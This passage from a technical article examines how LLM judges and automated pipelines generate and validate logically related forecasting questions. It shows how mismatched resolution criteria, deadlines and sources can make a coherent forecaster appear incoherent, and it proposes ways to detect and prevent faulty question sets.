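The epidemic examples show the difference between a looser condition and a vague one. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 10 makes the event broader but leaves it with a definite boundary, which "many people" lacks. In a country of 400,000, 15 infections per 100,000 is only 60 people, and a forecaster might reasonably decide that 60 isn't many. The forecaster could then give Q a lower probability than P without being incoherent.

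The rule against equivalent questions excludes pairs that PARAPHRASE already tests more strictly. These pairs can't cause spurious violations, because F(P) ≤ F(Q) must still hold when P and Q mean the same thing.

The email example breaks the prompt's rule because its implication needs an additional assumption, since an office network can deliver mail between its computers without an internet connection. This example may lead the judge to accept implications that depend on plausible assumptions. None of the seven examples contains two complete sets of resolution criteria, so they don't show the judge what a changed source or a dropped clause looks like.

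A model that writes its explanation first can work through the case before deciding, but its verdict can still contradict the explanation. FutureSearch had a language model review the forecasts of nine AI agents and found eight revisions in which the model reached one number but recorded another. The daytime example could lead to a similar error, because its verdict is to reject even though its explanation describes Q as a logical consequence of P.

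### How many sets the judge rejects

Paleka and colleagues report how many seed questions passed their quality filter, but they appear not to report how often the judge rejected derived sets or to estimate how many accepted sets were faulty. Their totals give a rough limit on the rejection rate. They used 200 negation sets, 200 paraphrase sets and 200 consequence sets, each of which needs only one seed from their 242 platform questions. If the generator made one attempt per seed, the judge rejected at most 42 sets of each type, or 17%. If it made repeated attempts, the judge may have rejected more.

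Yuan and colleagues do publish their judge's decisions.

| Relation | Candidate sets | Accepted | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Nested chain | 1,587 | 1,562 | 25 | 1.6% |
| Partition | 404 | 369 | 35 | 8.7% |

Partitions have the highest rejection rate, probably because they have to cover every outcome without overlap. But the rates reflect both the generator's mistakes and the judge's, so a low rate can mean that the generator makes few mistakes or that the judge misses them.

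Yuan and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen accepted sets of each kind by hand and found no false passes, meaning sets that the judge accepted even though the questions don't have the intended relation.

### What fifty clean sets can show

A sample of 50 can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose that a share p of the accepted sets is faulty. A randomly chosen set is then sound with probability 1 − p, and 50 independently chosen sets are all sound with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. Yuan and colleagues calculate the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

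(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.0582.

If more than 5.82% of the accepted sets were faulty, the chance of finding none in a sample of 50 would be less than one in twenty, so 5.82% is a 95% upper bound on the faulty share. The true share may be zero, but at that bound about 92 of the accepted negation pairs would be faulty.

Pooling all 150 sets gives (1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05 and a bound of 1.98%. As Yuan and colleagues state, this assumes that the three relations are equally common, but partitions make up only 369 of the 3,511 accepted sets in their test set. With the actual proportions, the bound is about 2.6%, since the faults could be concentrated among the more common negations and chains. Pooling also doesn't lower the bound for any single relation, so up to 5.82% of the partitions could still be faulty if the negations and chains were perfect.

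The bounds are much weaker for questions from prediction markets. Markets supplied only 243 of the 1,587 seeds, so a random sample of 50 negations contains about eight market questions, and eight clean sets give a bound of 31%. The hand-reading therefore can't rule out that spurious violations explain part of GPT-5.1's larger negation errors on market questions.

Yuan and colleagues present the exercise as a test of the judge, but a good generator could have produced the same result without a judge. If 1% of the generated negations were faulty and the judge accepted everything, a sample of 50 would still contain no faulty ones about 60% of the time. A researcher could test the judge more directly by taking sound sets of questions, introducing an error into each by changing a date, a source or an "at least", and counting how many of the altered sets the judge rejects.

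They also read none of the 61 rejected sets, so nobody knows how many were sound. If the judge tends to reject complicated questions, it may be removing the sets on which forecasters are most often incoherent, which would make the forecasters look more coherent than they are. At five minutes per set, reading all 61 would take about five hours.

Human reviewers can miss the same errors as the judge. Those in Fluri and colleagues' study accepted a paraphrase that had changed "deaths" to "casualties". Reviewers may also read a pair less carefully if they know that a judge has already approved it. Adding sets with deliberate errors to the sample, without telling reviewers which sets they are, would show how many errors the reviewers miss.

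### How reliable are language models at such judgments?

The nearest evidence comes from tests of logical inference, and it is mixed. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, but five did so less than 70% of the time. Whether the conclusion was believable did not affect the best models' answers, but it seemed to influence the weakest models'. A judge that relies on believability would accept the Asia example.

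Even strong models can do badly on other kinds of inference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences involving words like "probably". On a strict measure where guessing scores 0.5, only nine did better than chance. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675. Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote the questions for Yuan and colleagues, scored 0.570, below the much smaller Gemma 4 12B. A judge rarely has to reason about such words, so these scores don't predict how well a model compares resolution criteria. They do suggest that researchers should test a judge on the task it will perform instead of relying on its general ability.

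It is also easier to recognize that two texts are similar than that they are equivalent. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini picked the most similar logical formula but failed a ranking test of equivalence in 31% of cases on one dataset. The reverse happened in only 4%. Models generally did worse on the ranking test with negations than with equivalents.

Similarity scores from embeddings have the same weakness. *AEON* (2022) reports that BERT, an older language model, gives "accept" and "reject" a similarity of 0.846, where 1 is the maximum. A filter based on such scores could easily mistake a question for its opposite.

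Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, found that small models such as Llama 2 7B often contradicted themselves. In one example, the model accepted both a true statement about a Golden Globe winner and a false one that named a different film. The researchers negated a statement by replacing one name with another that they knew made it false. This doesn't work for forecasting. Swapping the teams in a prediction about who will win a match doesn't negate it, because the match can also end in a draw.

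They also tested whether a model gives the same answer to "p or q" and "q or p". A pipeline could test its judge in a similar way. If one question negates another, the second also negates the first, so swapping them shouldn't change the judge's verdict. This check takes only one extra call, and if the verdict changes, a person should read the pair.

### False alarms among automatic tests

*AEON* measured how often badly generated tests of language software cause false alarms. It used four older tools to create 8,000 test cases by altering existing sentences, and the tested software failed 3,262 of them. Three paid readers then reviewed each of 500 of these failures. About 44% were false alarms, and 71% of the altered sentences no longer meant the same as the originals. For example, one tool changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about an iPhone.

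Better generators don't necessarily solve the problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the full study behind the tests that Terragni describes, used the open language model Hermes 2 for the more difficult rewriting, and about 38% of the violations were still false alarms. False-alarm rates in 15 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 57%.

The study also shows that repeating a test doesn't remove false alarms caused by a faulty rewrite, because repetition averages out the forecaster's randomness but doesn't change the faulty text. The researchers ran each failed test ten times in total. Of the false alarms with this cause, 46% failed every time, compared with 21% of the genuine errors. Counting only persistent violations therefore keeps a larger share of these false alarms than of the genuine errors.

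These rates probably overstate the problem for current pipelines, which use much better models and a judge. But the acceptable rate also falls as forecasters improve. FutureSearch reports that frontier agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright. If that is right, even a few faulty question sets could account for many of the remaining failures.

### Searching for a scenario that breaks the relation

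A pipeline can ask a model to find a case where the relation fails, rather than ask whether it holds. For a negation, the model describes a future in which both questions resolve Yes or both resolve No. The pipeline then makes two more model calls, each given the scenario and one of the questions to resolve. If the answers are the same, the questions aren't negations of each other.

For example, a judge might accept "Will the central bank's policy rate be above 3% on June 30, 2028?" and "Will it be below 3% on that date?" as opposites. Both resolve No if the rate is exactly 3%, which is quite likely because central banks usually change rates in steps of 0.25 percentage points.

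*LogicSkills* (2026) tests a formal version of this skill. The model has to construct a small imaginary world in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false, and the program Z3 checks the result. Any such world counts as correct, because a single counterexample is enough to show that the argument is invalid. A person can check one scenario more quickly than two paragraphs of criteria. But if the scenario is in ordinary language, no program can confirm that the model applied the criteria correctly.

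Trying five scenarios takes about eleven calls per pair, compared with one for a simple judge. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The model may also produce far-fetched scenarios, such as a country dissolving before its statistics office publishes the data. A scenario with a probability of 0.1% changes a coherent forecaster's total by at most 0.001, which is well within the tolerance, so the model should also estimate how likely each scenario is. Neither Paleka and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report trying this method.

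### Listing every joint outcome

The four questions in an ANDOR set have 16 combinations of answers, but the intended relation permits only four: all Yes, all No, and the two in which only the disjunction and one seed resolve Yes. A model that hasn't been told the intended relation can list the combinations that could really occur, and a program can compare that list with these four.

An extra combination of answers in the list means that one of the questions is faulty, and a missing one means that the seeds constrain each other. For example, a combination would be missing if the seeds were questions on whether SpaceX will land people on Mars and whether anyone will. An ordinary judge would accept that set because its conjunction and disjunction are correct.

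A researcher can also use the list to repair a faulty set. If two questions meant to be opposites can both resolve No but can't both resolve Yes, their probabilities must add to at most 1. The researcher can check forecasts against that condition instead of discarding the pair.

Saguillo and colleagues tried this with a small DeepSeek reasoning model on 128 Polymarket markets, each of which had several outcomes, exactly one of which could occur. The model returned a readable list for 124 markets, and 101 of those lists (81%) were correct. It performed poorly on markets with many outcomes, so the researchers later kept the four most heavily traded outcomes and combined the rest into a fifth.

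The researchers then used the model to search 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections for logical connections. After a program had checked the model's lists, 374 pairs remained, but the researchers checked these by hand and found only 13 correct. Many of the others had a weaker connection, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the election. In others, the model had confused two results, such as the popular vote and the electoral vote.

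The success rate was only 13 in 374 because almost all of the original pairs were unrelated, so wrongly connecting fewer than 1% of them produced more false connections than real ones. In a question-writing pipeline, most candidate sets already have the intended relation, so the same error rate would produce a much smaller share of false connections.

### Negating twice

A pipeline can have the generator negate the seed question twice and compare the result with the original. If the first negation dropped a requirement, such as the astronauts' safe return, the second can't restore it, so the two texts will differ. This takes two extra calls. The check compares texts that should be equivalent, and the ranking results for logical formulas suggest that recognizing equivalence is easier than recognizing opposites.

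However, an error that the generator makes both times can go unnoticed. For example, if the generator copies the Moon question's clause about unclear information into the negation unchanged, it will probably copy the clause again when it negates the negation. The double negation then matches the seed, even though the first negation is wrong.

Paleka and colleagues remark that a question negated twice is likely to be very similar to the original. They say this to explain why their self-correcting forecaster should work well with negations, but they don't use it to verify questions or measure how often it is true.

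### Translating the criteria into logic

A stricter method is to translate both sets of criteria into first-order logic, a formal language with exact symbols for words such as "not", "and" and "every". A program can then test the relation. *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) tests equivalence by having the program Z3 search for a situation where one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. To check a negation, the program would search for a situation where both are true or both are false, and to check that P implies Q, one where P is true and Q is false.

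The method includes a step for matching the names of properties across formulas, because a program would otherwise treat "lands on Mars" and "reaches the surface of Mars" as unrelated. This step can hide the mistake the check is meant to find. For example, a paraphrase from Fluri and colleagues pairs a threshold of at least 100 deaths with one of at least 100 casualties. If the matching step treats deaths and casualties as the same property, the program will report that the questions are equivalent. If it instead adds the rule that casualties include deaths, the program can find a counterexample with 40 deaths and 120 casualties.

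The models tested in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* all translated its test sentences into first-order logic well. Resolution criteria are harder to translate, because a phrase such as "credible reports" has no obvious formula. An easier compromise is to have a model extract the threshold, deadline and source from each question, then compare them with ordinary code. This would catch a changed number or date without translating the whole text.

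### Resolving past sets

Once the events are over, researchers can resolve every question in a set separately and check for combinations of outcomes that the relation rules out, such as a Yes to both a question and its negation. This can reveal cases that nobody imagined, like the shared title at the World Blitz Chess Championship. Deducing the outcome of each negation from that of its seed question, as Yuan and colleagues do, can't test the relation because it assumes that the relation holds.

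Errors in resolving the questions limit this method. Paleka and colleagues attribute half of their automatic resolver's discrepancies to contradictory information online. If a resolver is wrong 5% of the time, independently for each question, it will get exactly one answer wrong in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of sound negation pairs, and those pairs will look faulty. Among 1,580 sound pairs, about 150 would be wrongly flagged. Bosse and colleagues found that a person with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, rechecking both questions in each flagged pair would take about 65 hours.

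A faulty pair can also look sound. If the central bank's rate has a 10% chance of being exactly 3%, then nine times out of ten one of the two questions will resolve Yes and the other No, as opposites would. But a coherent forecaster that knows this chance will always give the two questions probabilities that add up to 90% instead of 100%.

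## When do mismatched resolution criteria make a coherent forecaster look incoherent?

If two questions that look like opposites can both resolve No, or both resolve Yes, a coherent forecaster's probabilities for them usually won't add to 1. We can calculate the size of the gap. Let A and B be two questions that the generator intended as opposites, and count Yes as 1 and No as 0. The answers add to 2 if both resolve Yes, to 0 if both resolve No, and to 1 otherwise. A coherent forecaster's probabilities therefore satisfy

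F(A) + F(B) − 1 = Pr(both Yes) − Pr(both No).

Two faults can cancel out. If there is a 6% chance that both resolve Yes and a 6% chance that both resolve No, the probabilities add to exactly 1, and the pair passes although the questions aren't opposites. For two questions that should be paraphrases, the same reasoning gives

F(A) − F(B) = Pr(only A resolves Yes) − Pr(only B resolves Yes).

Whether a gap in resolution criteria matters depends on how likely the event is. Under the cut-off of 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues use, a paraphrase of a question at 50% fails if the new wording adds about 10 percentage points to the probability. The increase needed to fail is about 9 points at 20%, 5 points at 5%, and 3 points at 1%. A loophole with a 3% chance of mattering is therefore harmless in a question about a close election, but it can cause a paraphrase to fail when the event is very unlikely.

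### Default clauses

A default clause says how a question resolves if the evidence is unclear. Suppose a generator copies a No default from the seed question into its negation, as it might with the sample question about a Russian Moon landing. A forecaster gives a 45% chance to clear evidence for Yes on the seed, 45% to clear evidence for No, and 10% to unclear evidence. Unclear evidence would resolve both questions No, so the forecaster should answer 0.45 to each. These answers add to 0.90, and the arbitrage score is 0.01005, just over the cut-off.

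The table shows the same forecaster's answers under different default clauses.

| If evidence is unclear, P resolves | If evidence is unclear, ¬P resolves | F(P) | F(¬P) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.010 |
| No | Yes | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Void | Void | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Void | No | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.003 |

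Voiding both questions in the unclear cases works because the forecaster then ignores those cases and divides the remaining 90% equally. The last row shows a faulty pair that passes the coherence check.

Suppose a question and its negation both default to No when the evidence is unclear. If a clear Yes and a clear No are equally likely and the chance of unclear evidence is u, the score is −log(1 − u²). The score is 0.0025 when u is 5% and 0.041 when u is 20%, so doubling u roughly quadruples the score. The same u gives a higher score when a clear Yes is unlikely. With a 3% chance of a clear Yes, 5% of unclear evidence and 92% of a clear No, the forecaster answers 0.03 to the question and 0.92 to its negation, and the score is 0.013.

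The apparent incoherence can be larger in larger sets of questions. If all five questions in a partition default to Yes when the evidence is unclear, and there is a 10% chance that it will be, a coherent forecaster's probabilities add to 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4. If all five default to No, they add to 0.9.

### Deadlines and start dates

Suppose P has a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. Q, which is independent of P, has an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2029. The two seed questions are whether P happens by the end of 2027 and whether Q happens by the end of 2029, so the correct conjunction has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

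A generator might shorten the conjunction to "Will both of the following happen by the end of 2029?" The correct probability for that question is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. The AND check requires a conjunction to be no more likely than either seed, which limits this one to 20%. The forecaster has answered all three questions correctly, but the set scores 0.049, almost five times the cut-off.

In an ANDOR set, the generator might give both combined questions the later deadline. The correct probabilities are then 40% for the conjunction and 90% for the disjunction, which add to 130%, while those for the seed questions add to 100%. The 30-point gap equals the increase in the probability of P from the two extra years.

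The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the generator moves both deadlines to the end of 2027, and Q has a 60% chance by then, the correct forecast for the conjunction is 12%. This is within the AND check's limits of 0% and 20%, so the set passes.

Paleka and colleagues' instructions make this kind of error easy because they let the generator merge details of the two seeds into a simpler phrase. That is safe if both seeds have the same deadline, as in their published example about AI laws in the United States and Canada, but the generator must keep different deadlines separate. The date field may also mislead a forecaster that sees it, because the code gives a combined question the later of the two dates. If the generator drops the deadline for P, the only date left makes 2029 look like the deadline for P too.

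Even copying resolution criteria word for word can change a deadline. The Moon question resolves No if public information is unclear "by the resolution date", but that date isn't in the text. Its date field is set to December 31, 2030, a year after the deadline in its body. If a pipeline combines it with a question that resolves at the end of 2035, the new question gets the 2035 date. The copied clause then allows five more years for evidence to appear.

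A generator that takes its deadline from the Moon question's date field would give Russia an extra year. The extra year hardly matters if the event is very unlikely by either deadline. But if an event has a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030, a paraphrase with the later deadline scores 0.0102 and fails.

Start dates matter for events that can happen more than once. One question by Bosse and colleagues asks whether Poland or Romania will officially confirm a Russian drone or missile incursion between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Poland had confirmed one that September. If the negation asks whether neither country will confirm an incursion "by December 31, 2025", a forecaster could reasonably decide the answer is already No. It might give the seed 80% and the negation 1%, which produces a score of 0.135.

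### When the title and body disagree

The title of the sample question about SpaceX says "before 2030", but the body allows until the end of 2030, and the date field matches the body. In the Moon question, the title and body match, but the date field is a year late. A program therefore can't resolve such conflicts by always using the deadline in the title or always using the one in the date field.

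A faithful negation of the SpaceX question would keep the conflict, with one deadline in the title and the other in the body. The forecaster may then resolve the conflict the same way in both questions and pass. A generator that removes the conflict from the negation can do more harm. Suppose the forecaster gives SpaceX a 2% chance of landing people on Mars before 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2030. If it follows the title of the seed question, it answers 2%. If the negation uses the end of 2030 throughout, the forecaster answers 94%. The two answers sum to 96% instead of 100%, and the score is 0.011.

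If the forecaster instead follows Yuan and colleagues' rule that the criteria take priority over the question text, it gives the seed 6%, and the pair passes. But if the generator has edited the negation to match the title, the forecaster gives the negation 98%, so the total is 104% and the score is again 0.011.

### Sources, thresholds and definitions

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, study how prediction markets word questions about the same event. They find that nearly identical questions can resolve differently because they use different sources, cutoff times, or rules for exceptional cases such as disputes and cancellations. For example, the prediction market Kalshi resolves questions about the highest temperature in New York City using the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport.

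Suppose there is a 40% chance that Central Park reaches 90°F on a given day and a 52% chance that LaGuardia does. If one question asks whether Central Park will reach 90°F and the other asks whether LaGuardia will stay below it, the correct forecasts are 40% and 48%. These add to 88% rather than 100%, which gives a score of 0.015. Neither question is ambiguous on its own, so a filter that checks questions one at a time would accept both.

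Some sources differ by much more. Bosse and colleagues warn in a forecasting prompt that the website Trading Economics reports Ukraine's debt as 1.84 billion hryvnias and the International Monetary Fund reports 7 billion, because they define debt differently. (Both figures look far too small for a national debt, but they illustrate the problem.) A seed question could be whether the debt will be above 5 billion according to the Fund, and its negation whether it will be 5 billion or less according to Trading Economics. A well-informed forecaster might give these 95% and 97%. The score would then be about 1.9, almost 190 times the cut-off, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

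The difference between "at least" and "more than" can also be enough to fail a set. Another question by Bosse and colleagues asks whether the National Hurricane Center will list at least 15 named storms in the 2025 Atlantic season. Suppose a forecaster expects 15 storms on average before a season starts and uses a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. It gives "at least 15" a probability of 53.4% and "more than 15" a probability of 43.2%, because it gives exactly 15 storms a probability of about 10%. If the generator treats the two as paraphrases, the score is about 0.0105. The same change would matter much less in their question about whether coal's share of American electricity will be at least 16.00%, because the share is unlikely to be exactly that number.

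Definitions can be harder to compare. Fluri and colleagues' paraphrase replaced "deaths" with "casualties," which makes the event broader. If the chance of at least 100 deaths is 20% and the chance of at least 100 casualties is 30%, the score is 0.013.

The harvest question that Paleka and colleagues print defines success in two ways, which use different measures as well as different thresholds. The lower threshold, matching the five-year average, applies to yields, which usually means the amount grown per hectare. The higher one, 5% above the average, applies to total production. Production can rise while yields fall if more land is planted.

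Even if we ignore that difference, the threshold has a large effect. Suppose a forecaster expects the harvest to be 3% above average and uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance of at least matching the average is 73%, and the chance of exceeding it by at least 5% is 34%. If the forecaster uses the lower threshold for the seed and the generator uses the higher one for the negation, the answers are 73% and 66%, which add to 139% and give a score of 0.166. If the thresholds are swapped, the answers are 34% and 27%, which add to 61% and give the same score.

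### Details that disappear in a paraphrase

A paraphrase can also become broader when the generator leaves out part of the body. For example, if a paraphrase of the Moon question drops the requirement for a landing and a safe return, a flight around the Moon could also count.

For Russia, both events are so unlikely that the set would probably pass. For a country with a more active lunar program, a forecaster might give a 30% chance to a crewed flight and 8% to a landing and safe return, and the score would be 0.087. This is a problem for pipelines that make new questions by changing the country or company in an old one, because a mismatch that has no effect in the original question can cause a large violation in the new one.

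Other details matter less. The SpaceX question requires an astronaut to make a documented excursion on the surface of Mars. Almost any crew that landed alive would probably make one, so a paraphrase that omits this requirement might change the forecast only from 5% to 6%, giving a score of about 0.0005. The chance that a missing detail decides the answer therefore matters more than how many details a paraphrase omits.

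### When people write both questions

Prediction markets provide real examples of these mismatches because different companies often write questions about the same event. For example, traders bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform during the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, she danced on stage and appeared to mouth the lyrics, but it was unclear whether she was singing. Under Kalshi's rules, singing and dancing counted as a performance, but "just dancing in the background" did not.

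Kalshi settled the market under a rule for such cases at its last traded price, paying 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its market as Yes and paid the full dollar. The law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* discusses such disagreements between the two companies and notes that one operator may see enough evidence to pay out where another sees an ambiguity it must settle at its own discretion.

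In other cases, the two questions describe different events. In May 2026, Kevin Warsh was about to replace Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve. Kalshi asked whether the United States would confirm a new chair by May 15, and Polymarket asked whether Powell would depart as chair by May 16. *When confirmation isn't departure* (speculamarkets, 2026) reports that Kalshi's market resolved Yes and Polymarket's resolved No, because Powell stayed in the role for a short handover. Polymarket's price for his departure fell from 89% on Friday afternoon to about 7% by early Saturday. Many traders had apparently assumed that Powell would leave as soon as Warsh was confirmed.

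A generator could make the same assumption and write the departure as a consequence of the confirmation. A forecaster that understood the handover might give the confirmation 99% and the departure 7%. The CONSEQUENCE check would give this forecaster a score of about 2.0, while a forecaster that shared the traders' mistake and gave both events 89% would pass.

The evidence about two other pairs of markets is weaker. The blockchain company Monad's *Prediction Market Arbitrage* reports that Polymarket resolved a question about a government shutdown in 2024 as Yes even though no shutdown occurred, while Kalshi resolved its own question as No. It also describes two markets on an American bitcoin reserve, priced at 51% on Polymarket and 37% on Kalshi, and attributes the difference to Kalshi's stricter requirement for official confirmation. If one forecaster gave these probabilities to two supposed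 paraphrases, the score would be 0.020.

Two markets can have different prices even when their criteria match. Gebele and Matthes matched markets across ten platforms, had people check the matches, and found that prices still differed by 2% to 4% on average between equivalent markets. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of trading across platforms. The 14-point gap between the bitcoin markets is much larger than that average, so different criteria are a plausible explanation.

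Two questions with different criteria may also resolve the same way. CoinDesk (2024) describes two Polymarket markets on that year's presidential election. One would resolve once the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC had all called the race for the same candidate, or according to who was inaugurated if they hadn't. The other depended only on who was inaugurated. Donald Trump was both the declared winner and the person inaugurated, so both markets resolved the same way. A forecaster in November 2024 still had to consider the chance that the declared winner wouldn't take office. If that chance was 2%, a 59% forecast for the first market would imply about 58% for the second, a difference too small to fail a coherence check.

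### How faulty sets distort a violation rate

A few faulty sets can have a large or small effect on a forecaster's measured violation rate, depending on how high the rate is. Let e be the share of faulty sets in a test, and let s be the share of those faulty sets that the forecaster fails. The measured rate is then

measured rate = (1 − e) × true rate + e × s,

where the true rate is the forecaster's failure rate on sound sets. If we know e and s, we can rearrange this to find the true rate:

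true rate = (measured rate − e × s) / (1 − e).

This illustration uses e = 5.82%, the most that Yuan and colleagues could have missed by hand-reading in each type of set, at 95% confidence. It combines e with two rates that Paleka and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on their long-range questions, 7% for CONSEQUENCE and 49% for NEGATION. The figures come from different pipelines, so the results aren't estimates for either one.

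| Measured rate | True rate if every faulty set fails (s = 1) | True rate if no faulty set fails (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| 49% | 45.8% | 52.0% |

Faulty sets could explain most of the 7%, but very little of the 49%. They can also make the measured rate too low, because the forecaster may pass a faulty set when it might have failed a sound one.

s is probably well below 1, because some faults concern outcomes too unlikely to matter and others move a forecast in a direction the check permits, as in the conjunction with the earlier deadline. But s also depends on the forecaster. In the first example above, with two No defaults, a careful forecaster answers 0.45 to both questions and fails, while one that overlooks the default clause answers 0.50 to both and passes. As forecasters get better at reading resolution criteria, they may therefore fail more of the faulty sets and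 fewer of the sound ones.

Faulty sets also affect comparisons between forecasters. If two forecasters have the same s, faulty sets slightly shrink the measured difference between them but don't change their order. For example, true rates of 10% and 20% would appear 9.4 points apart if 5.82% of the sets were faulty. But if the better forecaster is also the more careful reader, the gap will be smaller still, and the order can reverse when the true rates are close.

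Mismatched criteria can distort average scores more than failure rates, because a single mismatched set can have a very large score. On the 200 negation pairs that Paleka and colleagues made from platform questions, o1-mini had an average score of 0.07. Adding 1.9, the score in the example about Ukraine's debt, to the score of one pair would raise that average by almost 0.01.

A researcher can use the formula to decide which sets to read by hand. If 5.82% of all sets are faulty and the forecaster fails every one of them, faulty sets make up 83% of the failures when the measured failure rate is 7%, but only 12% when it is 49%. A test of 300 sets with a 7% failure rate has only 21 failures. Reading them at five minutes each would take less than two hours and reveal more about spurious violations than reading 21 sets chosen at random, though it wouldn't find the faulty sets that the forecaster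 passed.

### Writing criteria that match

Bosse and colleagues give their question-writing agents detailed instructions that would prevent many of these faults. The agents must define every important term and give a start date, a deadline and a time zone. The source they choose must be certain to exist when the question resolves, such as a regular publication rather than a one-off report that someone might publish. A separate agent checks whether each numerical cutoff is exact, such as "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".

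These rules make each question clear, but a question set also needs the same choices in every question. The simplest way to achieve this is to write the definitions, source and dates once and have a program copy them into each question. The harvest question could be repaired like this, using the stricter of its two definitions:

| Part | Seed | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will India's wheat and rapeseed production in the 2023–24 winter season reach at least 105% of its five-season average? | Will India's wheat and rapeseed production in the 2023–24 winter season fail to reach at least 105% of its five-season average? |
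| Definition | Production is the combined weight of both crops. The average covers the five preceding winter seasons. | Same text |
| Source | The latest figures that India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare has published by the end of August 31, 2024, Indian time. | Same text |
| Rule | Resolves Yes if production is at least 105% of the average, and No if it is lower. | Resolves No if production is at least 105% of the average, and Yes if it is lower. |
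| Default | Resolves No if the ministry hasn't published the necessary figures by then. | Resolves Yes if the ministry hasn't published the necessary figures by then. |

The original accepted either official statistics or three reputable news sources, which might report different numbers. The new version names one source and specifies which figures to use if the ministry revises its estimates. The generator writes only the title, the rule and the default. A person or a judge can compare these much more quickly than two full paragraphs.

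The right default for when the evidence is unclear depends on the intended relation between the questions. A paraphrase should have the same default as its seed, and a negation should have the opposite one. In a partition, exactly one question should default to Yes. All questions in a nested chain can share a default, since all Yes and all No are both consistent with the chain. In a conjunction or disjunction, each event keeps its own default.

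Each event in a combined question also needs its own deadline. The conjunction from the earlier example should read "Will both of the following happen: (a) P by December 31, 2027, and (b) Q by December 31, 2029?" The program should insert these dates from the seeds, and replace phrases such as "the resolution date" with the actual date before it copies anything. It can then reject any finished question that contains a date or number not found in a seed. This check wouldn't detect a date attached to the wrong event, so the judge still has to look for that.

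The pipeline must finish improving a seed question before deriving others from it. Bosse and colleagues tell their agents to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the original question, and to change numerical thresholds if this makes the outcome more uncertain. That is sensible for a single question, but it would break the logical relations in a set if the agents improved each question separately. For example, a seed might ask whether inflation will be above 3%, and an agent might change the threshold in its negation to 2.5% because that outcome is less certain. If inflation were 2.8%, both questions would resolve No.

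## How can question sets be built for events years ahead?

Coherence tests are most useful for distant events, because nobody can score the accuracy of a forecast for 2040 until then. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026 and published the results in November, so even the oldest questions had only about six months to resolve.

Old questions can't fairly test how well current models forecast events years ahead. A fair test of three-year forecasts needs questions from three years ago and a model that has learned nothing since, which in 2026 means a model from 2023. Some subjects also have no suitable past questions, and Paleka and colleagues give the example of pandemics before 2020.

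A coherence test can be scored before its questions resolve, so the questions can have any deadline. Some of the Bayes' rule questions that Fluri and colleagues wrote in 2023 resolve as late as 2050. In one of their negation pairs, the first question is whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and the second is whether half or less will be.

### The 2028 question set

Paleka and colleagues built a larger long-range set in 2024. They started with the prompt that generates seed questions from topic tags and added two dates, one of them a target date of January 1, 2028. The prompt asks for events before that date or during that year, and the researchers changed about half of the example questions to use the target date. Both questions they print have January 1, 2028 as their deadline, so they cover events up to the end of 2027.

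The second is a creation date of October 1, 2024. A language model's training data ends some months before anyone uses the model, so without this date the generator might treat the end of its training data as the present. It could then produce a question about whether the Paris Olympics will open on schedule in July 2024, which anyone could have looked up by October. Including the creation date makes clear that those months have passed, but it doesn't supply information about what happened in them. The generator might still produce a question about whether a company will release a product before 2028 when the company already released it in August 2024. Finding such questions requires a search.

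The creation date can also serve as the start of the period a question covers. For example, one question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union between "the creation date of this question (October 1, 2024)" and January 1, 2028. Writing out the date matters because someone may create the negation later, when "the creation date of this question" would mean a different day.

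The other printed question asks whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years within the same period. Only three full calendar years fit, 2025 to 2027, so one year of slower growth would make the answer No. If the criteria require all three official figures by January 1, 2028, the answer can't be Yes, because the figure for 2027 won't exist yet. A negation that allowed a few more months for that figure would no longer be the opposite of the seed question.

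The quality filter kept 900 seeds. The pipeline turned them into 300 question sets for each of the ten checks, or 3,000 in total.

The forecaster also needs the current date. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, which came out in April 2025, usually treated 2024 as the future. Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet has a 10% chance each year. A forecaster that assumes it is January 2024 should give the event a 34% chance of happening before 2028, while one that assumes it is January 2027 should give it 10%. If a forecaster assumes the earlier date for the seed and the later one for the negation, it answers 34% and 90%, which gives a score of 0.092. Stating the date in every query prevents this mismatch.

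### Results on the 2028 set

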